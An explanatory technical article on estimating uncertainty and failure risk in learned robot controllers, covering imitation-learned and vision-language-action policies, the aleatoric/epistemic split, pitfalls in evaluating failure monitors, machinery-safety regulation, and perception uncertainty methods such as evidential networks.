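# Uncertainty estimation for real-time risk assessment in learned robot controllers

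## Learned robot controllers and the two kinds of uncertainty

Run-time uncertainty estimation is a family of methods for judging, while a robot is moving, how reliable its perception and control are. It matters most for robots that run on a learned controller, or policy, which is a neural network that maps sensor readings, and sometimes a written instruction, to actions. The network outputs motor commands for any input of the right format, even when the camera is pointed at a blank wall or an object that never appeared in training, and nothing in the commands marks them as guesses.

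Classical controllers have a different weakness, which is that they need an equation for the system they control. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) gives the example of an oven. The engineer writes an equation for how the oven warms and cools, picks a rule for the heater, and proves that the temperature settles at the chosen value. Nobody has an equation for a kitchen counter covered in dishes, so for such tasks engineers collect data and fit a network instead. Without the equation, they also lose the proof, and a run-time estimate of reliability is only a partial and much weaker substitute for it.

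### How a policy learns and acts

Most robot policies for handling objects start from imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task repeatedly while a computer records each observation (camera images, joint positions) with the action the person took. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given the recorded observations. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, provides 50 demonstrations per task as standard.

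Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a reward function, which gives points for good outcomes. The policy tries actions, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Trial and error on a real machine is slow and can be dangerous, so engineers often run it in simulation. They then face what El Mabsout describes as the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and real dynamics. *OVOGO* (2026) combines the two approaches by using value estimates from logged robot experience to improve a policy trained by imitation.

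Recent policies usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the policy processes a new image. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares single actions with chunks on 90 LIBERO tasks and reports that chunking raised average success from 68.9% to 89.2%. On a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, success rose from 28.0% to 75.2%. However, the robot cannot respond to new images while it carries out the chosen part of a chunk, and a monitor that reads only the policy's outputs gets new information only once per chunk.

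How does a network produce a whole chunk? Predicting the average demonstrated motion is a poor idea. If half the demonstrators reach around a mug from the left and half from the right, the average path goes through the mug. Generative policies avoid this by drawing one sample from the range of plausible motions, and the common technique is now flow matching. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, give a typical recipe. Take a recorded chunk $A$ and a block of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mix them in proportion $\tau$, a number between 0 and 1:

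$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

The network receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$, the robot's joint state and a summary of the images and instruction. Its training target is $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated motion. At run time there is no recorded chunk, so the policy starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, takes a step along it and repeats. ScaleVLA takes four such steps. On LIBERO, these produce a chunk of 16 actions, and the robot executes eight of them before planning again. Diffusion policies are closely related and learn to remove noise step by step.

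In this procedure, the first noise sample fully determines the chunk once the inputs, the network and the step settings are fixed, as *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) points out. Running the same policy on the same image with new noise therefore gives another possible chunk, though not always a very different one. Lazzati and colleagues, for example, found little branching between distinct strategies in the diffusion policies they trained.

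A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. According to *ActionCache* (2026), most VLAs consist of a vision-language model and an attached action head, which generates the motion. ScaleVLA puts a newly trained head on a frozen model of 552 billion parameters and takes a median of 216 milliseconds per chunk of actions on four data-centre GPUs. OpenVLA, an older and smaller system, works more like a text generator. It divides each of seven action dimensions into bins and assigns a probability to every bin.

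### Equal assurance in familiar and unfamiliar scenes

In *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026), those bin probabilities did no better than chance at separating failed runs from successful ones. The test used 100 held-out LIBERO runs, of which OpenVLA completed 58, and measured how often a failed run got a lower confidence than a successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and OpenVLA's own confidence, taken from its least certain action dimension, scored 0.4485. This is one model in one simulator, but the result is plausible because the probabilities reflect which actions went with similar images in the demonstrations, and imitation training contains no examples labelled as having already failed. After a missed grasp, the arm rises with an empty gripper, but the image still looks much like the lifting stage of a demonstration, so "keep lifting" remains the probable action.

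Other machine learning models can also be confident and wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduce a photograph that an image classifier mislabelled as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty. When a learned controller makes this kind of mistake, the robot also acts on it.

Tests under changed conditions show how much a policy can depend on its training scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) rewrote instructions to name a different object in the same scene, and the robot still went for the original object in nearly all runs. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark that alters LIBERO's objects and surroundings, attributes scores above 90% on the original tasks largely to memorised mappings. Scale helps somewhat. ScaleVLA averages 96.1% on the familiar LIBERO suites. Under LIBERO-PRO's alterations it averages 45.1%, against at most 31.3%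 for the smaller models in the same comparison. It produces action chunks in every altered run, although more than half of these runs fail.

### How small errors compound

A robot works in closed loop, so each action changes what the camera records next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic analysis of how mistakes can compound as a result. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states the demonstrator visited, and the task lasts $T$ steps. If that error rate held throughout, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\epsilon$. But the first mistake can push the robot into a state that no demonstration covers, where $\epsilon$ no longer applies and every remaining step may go wrong.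 The worst case is therefore about $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, because there are about $T$ chances of a first mistake and each can spoil up to $T$ steps. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.5 if the rate holds and about 25 in the worst case.

Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert label the states it reaches with the correct actions, and retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset. The growth can then be close to linear in $T$, provided the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes, but the expert must be available to label new states during training.

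Imitation is harder with continuous actions, because a steering angle is never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in physical systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Action chunks and diffusion policies fall outside the proof's assumptions and did better in the paper's simulations. For one class of smooth systems, Lazzati and colleagues showed that using chunks of $k$ steps reduces the worst-case growth factor for a task of $H$ steps from $2^H$ to roughly $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For a 20-step task and chunks of ten, that is a reduction from about a million to about 121. They attribute this to planning actions from earlier observations,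 when the state has had less time to drift away from the training data.

These are worst cases, and policies that finish nine tasks in ten evidently do not meet them often. Monitoring must still account for drift away from the training data during a rollout, which is one complete run of a policy on a task. A rollout can begin in an ordinary scene and leave the training data halfway through, so a check before the start is not enough.

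### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The right action can be hard to predict for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity that more data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which relevant training data would reduce. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

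Lazzati and colleagues examined a drawer-opening task that illustrates aleatoric uncertainty. The human demonstrators reach the handle, pause for several time steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pull. The image hardly changes during the pause, so for a policy that receives only the current image, waiting and pulling are both correct responses to the same input. Another thousand demonstrations would only give a better estimate of how often each occurs. Epistemic uncertainty arises when a policy trained only on opaque mugs has to handle a glass tumbler, and footage of tumblers would help reduce it.

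The drawer example also shows that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. When Lazzati and colleagues gave a policy an observation from several steps earlier instead of the current one, its prediction error at the pause fell sharply. Changing the input removed uncertainty that no amount of data could have removed. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a structural engineering paper, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) define an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. They write that the two terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that richer inputs lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model needs more data to fit. Policies that take in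 the whole history of observations tend to perform very poorly, and Lazzati and colleagues suspect this is why.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's second point, which matters more for safety, is that epistemic uncertainty makes events correlated. If a gripper has an independent 1% chance of dropping each cup, the chance that it drops ten in a row is one in $10^{20}$. If there is instead a 1% chance that the policy has learned the wrong grip force for this type of cup and will drop every one, the risk for any single cup is still 1%, but the chance of dropping all ten is also 1%.

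When several models predict the same quantity, a standard identity, the law of total variance, separates the two parts. Write $Y$ for the quantity and $M$ for a model picked at random from the set:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid M]\big)$$

The first term is the average spread the models predict, and the second is the spread between their mean predictions. People read the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. For example, three models might predict mean steering angles of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.30 radians, each with a standard deviation of 0.05.

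- The aleatoric variance is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$.
- The mean angle is 0.18, so the models deviate from it by −0.08, −0.04 and 0.12. The average of the squares, about 0.0075, is the epistemic variance.
- The total is about 0.0100, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.10.

Three quarters of the variance here comes from disagreement between the models. If all three had predicted 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the total variance would have been practically the same, but none of it would have come from disagreement. More training data would probably help in the first case but not in the second, and some researchers have tried to make the robot respond differently in the two cases.

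The arithmetic is exact, but the two parts may not measure the kinds of uncertainty they are named for. A common worry about ensembles, as such sets of models are called, is that models with the same gap in their training data can agree on a wrong angle. The 0.05 also comes from a network and can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* cites an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues on a related split that uses entropy instead of variance. Across twelve methods, the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. If the two numbers rise and fall together that closely, separating them gives a robot little extra information, though the total may still be a useful warning.

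### From an estimate to a response

An uncertainty estimate, such as 0.10 radians, is not enough on its own to decide whether a robot should stop. The monitor first converts the estimate into a risk score, which measures how likely or how severe some defined bad event is within a defined time. A threshold turns the score into an alarm, and the alarm triggers a response, such as slowing down or calling a person. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes detectors that cover most of these steps. They read a VLA's internal activations, compute a failure risk from them as the rollout proceeds, and raise a flag when the risk crosses a threshold set by conformal prediction, a method that derives the threshold from held-out runs. Godwin's study ranks runs by risk but includes no threshold or response. A detector can succeed at one step and fail at the next. In a newly cluttered room, for example, it may rank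 failures well and still flag the wrong runs, because the clutter has shifted all its scores relative to the old threshold.

The "bad event" also needs a careful definition, since unfamiliarity, task failure and physical harm are easy to confuse. An input is unfamiliar when it differs from the training data, but a policy can still succeed on it. ScaleVLA, for example, completed 45.1% of its deliberately altered runs. The same policy failed about one in ten runs on LIBERO's long tasks without any alterations, so failure does not require an unfamiliar scene.

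Harm is distinct from task failure. A gripper that misses an object fails without hurting anyone, and an arm can strike someone's hand while delivering a cup to the right place. Control engineers usually define safety as staying out of a forbidden set of states, whether or not the task succeeds. In El Mabsout's oven example, the goal is to settle at 200°F and the safety rule is never to reach 400°F. A controller that overshoots to 420°F before settling at 200°F completes the task but breaks the safety rule. A dataset of task outcomes would count that run as a success, so a monitor trained on that dataset would learn nothing about the overshoot.

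## Defining the event to predict and the test the score must pass

The designers of a monitor must first choose the event that its risk score will predict, such as a collision, a contact force above a limit, a dropped object or a failed task. A score that predicts one of these well can be useless for the others. Researchers often leave the choice vague. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of risk. Some papers used the word for randomness in the environment, others for entry into an error state or the value of a cost function. The review encourages researchers to describe the risk explicitly, including who or what could be harmed, how badly, how often and when.

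A definition is good enough if two people watching the same recording would agree on whether the event happened and when it began. "The robot mishandles the glass" fails this test, but "the glass leaves the gripper more than 5 cm above the table" passes. The definition also needs a horizon, which is the period the prediction covers, because nobody can interpret a risk score without one. A robot with a 0.1% chance of dropping a glass in any given second has about a 6% chance of dropping it during a one-minute rollout.

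The test must also weight misses and false alarms by their consequences. Suppose a robot moves drinking glasses and fails in 50 of every 1,000 rollouts. Monitor A catches 95% of the failures in time but raises a false alarm in 20% of the successful rollouts. Monitor B catches 70% in time, with false alarms in 3%. Each false alarm takes an operator one minute to handle, and each missed failure takes 30 minutes to clean up.

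- Monitor A misses 2.5 failures on average and raises 190 false alarms, which costs 265 minutes.
- Monitor B misses 15 failures and raises 28.5 false alarms, which costs about 479 minutes.

If the robot moves plastic cups instead and a miss takes up five minutes of an operator's time, A takes up about 203 minutes and B about 104. The two monitors take up equal time when a miss takes roughly 13 times as long to deal with as a false alarm. The same times per miss and per false alarm later help to set the alarm threshold. Operator time is a poor measure of an injury such as a crushed hand, but there is an established way of thinking about the risk of injury.

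### What the machinery-safety rules require

ISO 12100 is the general international standard for assessing the risks of machines. Its latest draft, which Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) previews, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means physical injury or damage to health. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), uses nearly the same definition. Task failures that injure nobody, such as dropping a plastic cup, therefore carry almost no risk in this sense.

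The Machinery Regulation also sets the order in which manufacturers must deal with a hazard. They eliminate it by design if they can, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. A run-time monitor is at best a protective measure, so if a lighter arm or a lower speed would remove the hazard, the manufacturer has to consider that first.

The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, two drafts of a new edition failed in votes, and a third went out for comment in summer 2026. The third draft extends the standard's scope to machine learning and tells designers to consider unintended self-developing behaviour of AI when they look for hazards. IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, calls it essentially an editorial revision.

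ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the new edition assigns each safety function a default performance level, which specifies how reliably it must work. For a protective stop, the default is PL d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard also limits the force and pressure of contact between robot and person, so an engineer who wants to predict "excess force" can start from those limits.

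Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025), which covers complete robot installations, does not apply to household robots or to service robots in places open to the public. Many of the kitchen tasks in robot-learning research would therefore fall outside it. The forewords to Part 2 and to Part 1, which covers the robot itself, list the main changes since 2011, including new cybersecurity requirements, but neither list includes anything about AI.

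Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, an outside body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function (European Parliament, *Regulation on machinery products*). The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a network with frozen weights counts. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these records for a year.

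The Machinery Regulation's general principles and rules for control systems don't mention run-time uncertainty estimates. More detailed rules may follow, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's law on AI in machines in July 2026. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, and that these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Harmonised standards on AI under the regulation don't exist yet, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

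A technical report by ISO/IEC (2024) considers both using AI as part of a safety function and using a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls. The second arrangement looks far easier to justify for now. With it, a laser scanner and a protective stop would protect people, and the learned monitor would mainly prevent broken glasses and failed tasks.

### How early an alarm has to come

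An alarm is only useful if there is still time to act on it. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, require a detector to be accurate and fast enough for the system to reach a safe state before the risk becomes unacceptable. For a moving robot, a short calculation gives the deadline. With speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and braking deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

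$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot that moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts after 0.4 s and brakes at 3 m/s² travels 0.6 m before the brakes engage and 0.375 m while braking, so it needs about 0.98 m and 0.9 s to stop. If an obstacle is half a metre away when the alarm sounds, the robot will hit it even if the alarm is accurate.

The 0.4 s has to cover everything from the camera exposure to the signal that engages the brakes, including the networks' computing time. Action chunks can add further delay. If the robot carries out eight actions at 20 per second before planning again, and the monitor reads only the policy's outputs, up to 0.4 s can pass before the monitor receives anything new. In that time the robot covers another 0.6 m. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.44 m during the 0.9 s it needs to stop.

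Lower speed greatly shortens the stopping distance. ISO 10218 caps its "reduced speed" function at 250 mm/s, and at that speed the same robot stops within about 0.11 m.

Task failures usually leave more time, but how much depends on the robot and the type of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports when GR00T, a robot policy from Nvidia, failed. On a real robot, failed grasps made up 57% of failures and happened 4.7 seconds into the run on average, compared with 12.0 seconds in one of the simulated test sets. A monitor that needs eight seconds of history could do well in that simulation but warn too late for most failed grasps on the real robot.

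### Measures of a monitor's quality

Evaluators usually run a policy many times, label each rollout as a success or failure, and replay the recordings through the monitor. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as detected if the monitor raises a warning at any step of the failed rollout. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with at least one warning. Detection time is the step of the first warning in a failed rollout.

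Under this counting rule, a warning after the glass has shattered is still a detection. The early detection rate is stricter and counts only alarms that come no later than the onset of failure. It doesn't measure how much earlier they come, so for collisions it makes sense to measure the lead time and compare it with the time the robot needs to stop. Average detection time can also mislead, because a monitor that goes off at random near the start of many rollouts will have an excellent average despite its high false-alarm rate.

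All these numbers depend on the threshold. To compare monitors without choosing one, researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, defines it as the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}(\mathrm{FPR})\; d\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Here TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false-alarm rate. The AUROC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The paper on latent probing uses a variant that averages the early detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 0.4. This excludes the least practical part of the curve, although a monitor that interrupts four in ten successful rollouts would still be hard to use.

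AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a monitor divides all its scores by ten, its AUROC stays the same, but a "3%" may now mean a 30% chance of failure. Two other measures check the probabilities themselves. For the expected calibration error, the evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into bins and compares the average predicted probability $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the observed frequency $\bar y_b$. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each prediction $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success:

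$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 rollouts fail. A monitor that always outputs 5% has a calibration error of zero, but it does not distinguish between rollouts. Its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.0475. Another monitor outputs 50% for 80 rollouts, of which 40 fail, and 1% for the remaining 920, of which ten fail. It is also almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.030. A monitor that always outputs zero scores 0.050. When failures are rare, even constant predictions get small Brier scores, so a small score means little unless it is compared with theirs.

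### How AUROC can flatter a monitor

A monitor produces a score at every step, but AUROC is computed from one number per rollout. If that number is the rollout's highest score, a monitor can have a perfect AUROC even if it detects failures long after they happen. For example, the better of two monitors in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, but its median alarm came 10 steps after the onset of failure. The other caught 95%, and its median alarm came 25 steps after onset.

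Failures are easier to recognise when the recording continues long after they begin. In the same study, OpenVLA's failed simulated runs continued to the step limit, so 64 to 66% of their frames came after the onset of failure. On the real robot, an operator stopped failing attempts early, and only 9 to 14% of the frames came after the onset. The median AUROC for OpenVLA in simulation was between 0.86 and 1.00 even with the data cut to the size of the robot dataset, while the figures for the real robot were only 0.70 and 0.60. The amount of data therefore does not explain the gap, which the paper attributes to how much of each failure the recordings contain.

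A monitor can get a perfect AUROC without using any observations of the robot. Simulated benchmarks usually end a successful rollout as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failed one continues until time runs out. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured this on LIBERO-Spatial, one of the LIBERO task suites. Successful runs took a median of 13 replanning steps and failed runs 28, and a count of the steps separated them with an AUROC of 1.000. But at step 10, every run still in progress has a count of 10, so the count would predict failure no better than chance. The same difference in run length inflates the AUROC of any score that tends to rise with time.

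*EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early-warning claims, cites similar results from the RESCUE study. In RESCUE, a counter of action chunks also reached 1.000, and a monitor of task progress dropped from 0.979 to 0.637 in a control test on early exposure. It is unclear how many published results have this problem. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* found it in its own benchmark and did not audit other people's.

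One remedy is to cut every rollout of a task to the same length before scoring it. This removes the advantage a score can get from elapsed time, but it also discards failures that begin late. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* therefore recommends a risk-set AUROC, which resembles landmark analysis in medical statistics. At each time $t$, the evaluator compares only the runs still in progress, using only what the monitor has received so far. Late in the task, the remaining successes are the unusually slow ones, so a late AUROC describes a harder and less typical comparison. It still matches how a monitor is used, because only unfinished runs need alarms.

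Elapsed time is still useful to a robot. If nearly every success takes 13 steps, a run at step 25 is probably in trouble, and a timeout will catch it with little computation. A learned monitor should at least beat that timeout.

### How many rollouts a claim needs

A robot that completes 300 rollouts without a failure could still have a failure rate above zero. If its true rate is $p$ and the rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

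$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 rollouts without a failure, the bound is about 1%. A single failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts without a failure, or 50 hours at one minute each. Such trials can't establish the reliability that machinery standards require of a protective stop. To show a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without one, or roughly 340 years. Safety engineers instead calculate such figures from component failure rates and redundancy, but no comparable calculation exists for a neural network's mistakes.

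Claims about the monitor need even more data, because only failed rollouts can test its detection rate. If the policy fails 5% of the time, 300 rollouts contain about 15 failures. If the monitor catches all 15, its detection rate is at least 82%, with 95% confidence. To support a claim of 99%, it would have to catch 299 failures in a row, which would take about 6,000 rollouts. Studies on real robots are usually much smaller. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports an AUROC of 0.84 for the best monitor on one real-robot policy, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00.

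The rollouts must also be independent and resemble the robot's actual work. Three hundred runs with the same mug on the same table provide very little evidence of how the robot will handle glass tumblers.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, extend this kind of reasoning from failure rates to costs. Their bounds hold for any policy, however complex, and for a finite number of rollouts. They cover the average cost of a rollout, the value at risk (a level that the cost exceeds in, say, 5% of rollouts) and the conditional value at risk (roughly, the average cost of the worst 5%). When severity matters, an engineer can, for example, record the peak contact force in each of 59 rollouts and use the largest as an upper bound on the 95th percentile, with 95% confidence. The bound fails only if all 59 values lie below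 the true percentile, which has probability $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%.

The bounds assume that the simulator matches reality exactly and that the rollouts are independent draws from the same distribution. Repeated runs on a physical robot can replace the simulator. Vincent and colleagues calculate how much confidence in the bounds falls when simulation and reality differ by a given amount, but the engineer has to supply that amount. The bounds describe the policy's rollouts as a group, so an operator can't use them to tell whether the rollout in progress is about to go wrong.

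They also show that the bounds need a correction when an engineer tests several policies and keeps the best, since that policy may have done best by chance. With 20 candidates, a simple correction divides the permitted 5% error by 20. A policy with no failures in 300 rollouts then gets an upper bound of about 2% instead of 1%. The same correction applies when someone tries 20 uncertainty scores on one set of recordings and reports the best.

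## Estimating uncertainty in what the robot perceives

Many robots use separate perception networks to turn camera images and laser scans into quantities such as the distance to a glass, the slope of the ground or the position of a person. An error in one of these quantities affects everything the robot computes from it. If the depth network places a glass 5 cm too far away, even a flawless grasping routine will knock it over. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no explicit distance estimate, so the methods below mainly suit vehicles, robots with separate perception, and monitors that process camera images alongside a policy.

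### Networks that output a variance

The simplest approach gives the network two outputs for each quantity, an estimate $\hat y$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Training data contain true distances but no true variances, so the network has to learn the variance from its own errors. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, showed how to do this for images, with a loss that goes back to the 1990s. For one pixel with true distance $y$, the loss is

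$$L = \frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian distribution, without its constant term. A large variance reduces the penalty for errors in the first term but increases the second term, so the network can't minimize the loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere.

Suppose the true distance is 2.0 m and the network estimates 2.3 m.

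- With $\sigma$ = 0.1 m, the loss is 4.50 − 2.30 = 2.20.
- With $\sigma$ = 0.3 m, it is 0.50 − 1.20 = −0.70.
- With $\sigma$ = 1 m, it is 0.05 + 0 = 0.05.

The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error. At run time the true distance is unknown, so the network can at best learn the typical error for pixels that look alike. If the rim of a glass produces errors of 0.1 m half the time and 0.5 m the other half, the variance that minimizes the loss is the mean squared error, 0.13 m², which gives a $\sigma$ of 0.36 m.

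In their experiments, Kendall and Gal used a version of the loss with absolute instead of squared errors, which usually works better for images. The learned variances were large at the edges of objects, on reflective surfaces and at long range, where depth networks are often inaccurate. The extra output needed almost no computation. It also made the depth estimates more accurate on one of two datasets, because the loss gives less weight to pixels where the network can't predict depth accurately.

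However, the loss covers only the training images. The network learns to predict the variance from the image, just as it does the distance, and nothing in the loss makes the variance rise on unfamiliar kinds of images. Kendall and Gal tested this by training a depth network on outdoor scenes and running it on indoor rooms. The average learned variance fell from 0.485 outdoors to 0.461 indoors. Epistemic uncertainty, estimated by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout), rose from 2.78 to 4.87. A network trained in kitchens could therefore estimate a distance in a greenhouse as 1.20 m, give or take 2 cm, and be wrong by half a metre.

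The result was less clear-cut for a network that labels objects instead of measuring distances. When the images changed from road scenes to indoor rooms, its aleatoric measure more than doubled, while the dropout measure rose almost ninefold. But dropout was slow, because a single pass over one image took 150 milliseconds and 50 passes often took 50 times as long, or 7.5 seconds.

### Evidential networks and their critics

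Evidential networks are designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. An evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs just one set. For three classes, the parameters are three positive numbers $\beta_1, \beta_2, \beta_3$. The mean probability of class $b$ is $\beta_b/\beta_0$, where $\beta_0$ is the sum of all three, called the total evidence.

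If a network outputs the Dirichlet parameters (2, 2, 2) or (200, 200, 200), each of the three classes has a mean probability of one third. The standard deviation of each probability is about 0.18 for (2, 2, 2) and about 0.02 for (200, 200, 200). People interpret the larger value as ignorance and the smaller one as good evidence that the three classes are equally likely.

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023), an off-road navigation system, uses this approach because it needs only one network evaluation and little memory. Ensembles are popular in off-road navigation, but small robots have little computing power to spare. On the four-legged robot in the EVORA tests, image labelling, terrain prediction and planning shared one small computer, and the planner could reliably replan only five times a second.

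But does the total evidence measure how much relevant data the network has had? Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a wide class of evidential classifiers it does not. They considered the ideal case of unlimited data and a fully flexible network. If $\eta_b(x)$ is the true probability of class $b$ for input $x$, and the network starts from a flat prior, training with the common losses pushes the output towards

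$$\beta_b = 1 + \nu\,\eta_b(x)$$

The researcher sets the constant $\nu$ through the strength of a regularising term in the loss. With three classes and $\nu = 10$, the total evidence settles at 13, however much data the researcher adds. Setting $\nu = 100$ would raise the total to 103 on the same data and make the network appear about eight times as well informed. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink towards zero as relevant data accumulate, but this estimate levels off at a value determined by the choice of $\nu$.

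*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert et al., 2024) likewise describes these measures as relative rather than absolute. An engineer could use them to rank two inputs, but a value of 0.2 has no fixed meaning.

Defenders accept much of this criticism. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper about clicks on search results, acknowledges proofs that evidential losses are lowest when the distribution collapses to a single point, leaving no epistemic uncertainty. In practice, researchers prevent the collapse by adding a regularising term and stopping training early. The paper treats the resulting estimate as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure of uncertainty.

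Shen and colleagues also suggest that evidential networks test well because they work as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. They propose training models on resampled data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the disagreement between them. This ties the uncertainty estimate to the data again but requires more computation. Evidential networks also learn nothing from training samples for which they output zero evidence, which hurts their accuracy on large datasets. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) corrects this with an extra term in the loss, but doesn't address the objection about what the evidence means.

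It therefore seems safest for a robot to treat the total evidence as a familiarity score and to set the score's threshold from data. EVORA nearly does this.

### How terrain uncertainty becomes a driving cost

EVORA predicts traction, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed its controller commands. The ratio is close to 1 on dry ground and 0 when the robot is stuck in a bush. A network takes the heights and terrain labels for each patch of ground and outputs a probability for each of several traction levels.

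A full distribution is useful because similar-looking plants can behave very differently. Suppose a patch of bushes has a 70% chance of traction 0.9 and a 30% chance of 0.1. The mean is 0.66, but the robot will never experience that traction. EVORA's planner instead simulates each route with the average of the lowest part of the distribution. The average of the lowest 40% is 0.3, so a shortcut through the bushes has to save a lot of time to be worth taking.

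These probabilities are only useful on familiar terrain. A second network therefore estimates the density of similar terrain features in the training data, and the evidence $n$ is proportional to that density. EVORA adds $n$ times the predicted probabilities to a flat prior of 1 per level, then normalizes. With three levels, predicted probabilities of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and $n = 97$, the result is (0.11, 0.20, 0.69), almost unchanged. With $n = 0.3$, it is (0.31, 0.32, 0.37), which is nearly uniform. The planner also adds a penalty for any patch whose density falls below a threshold, such as the lowest density in the training data.

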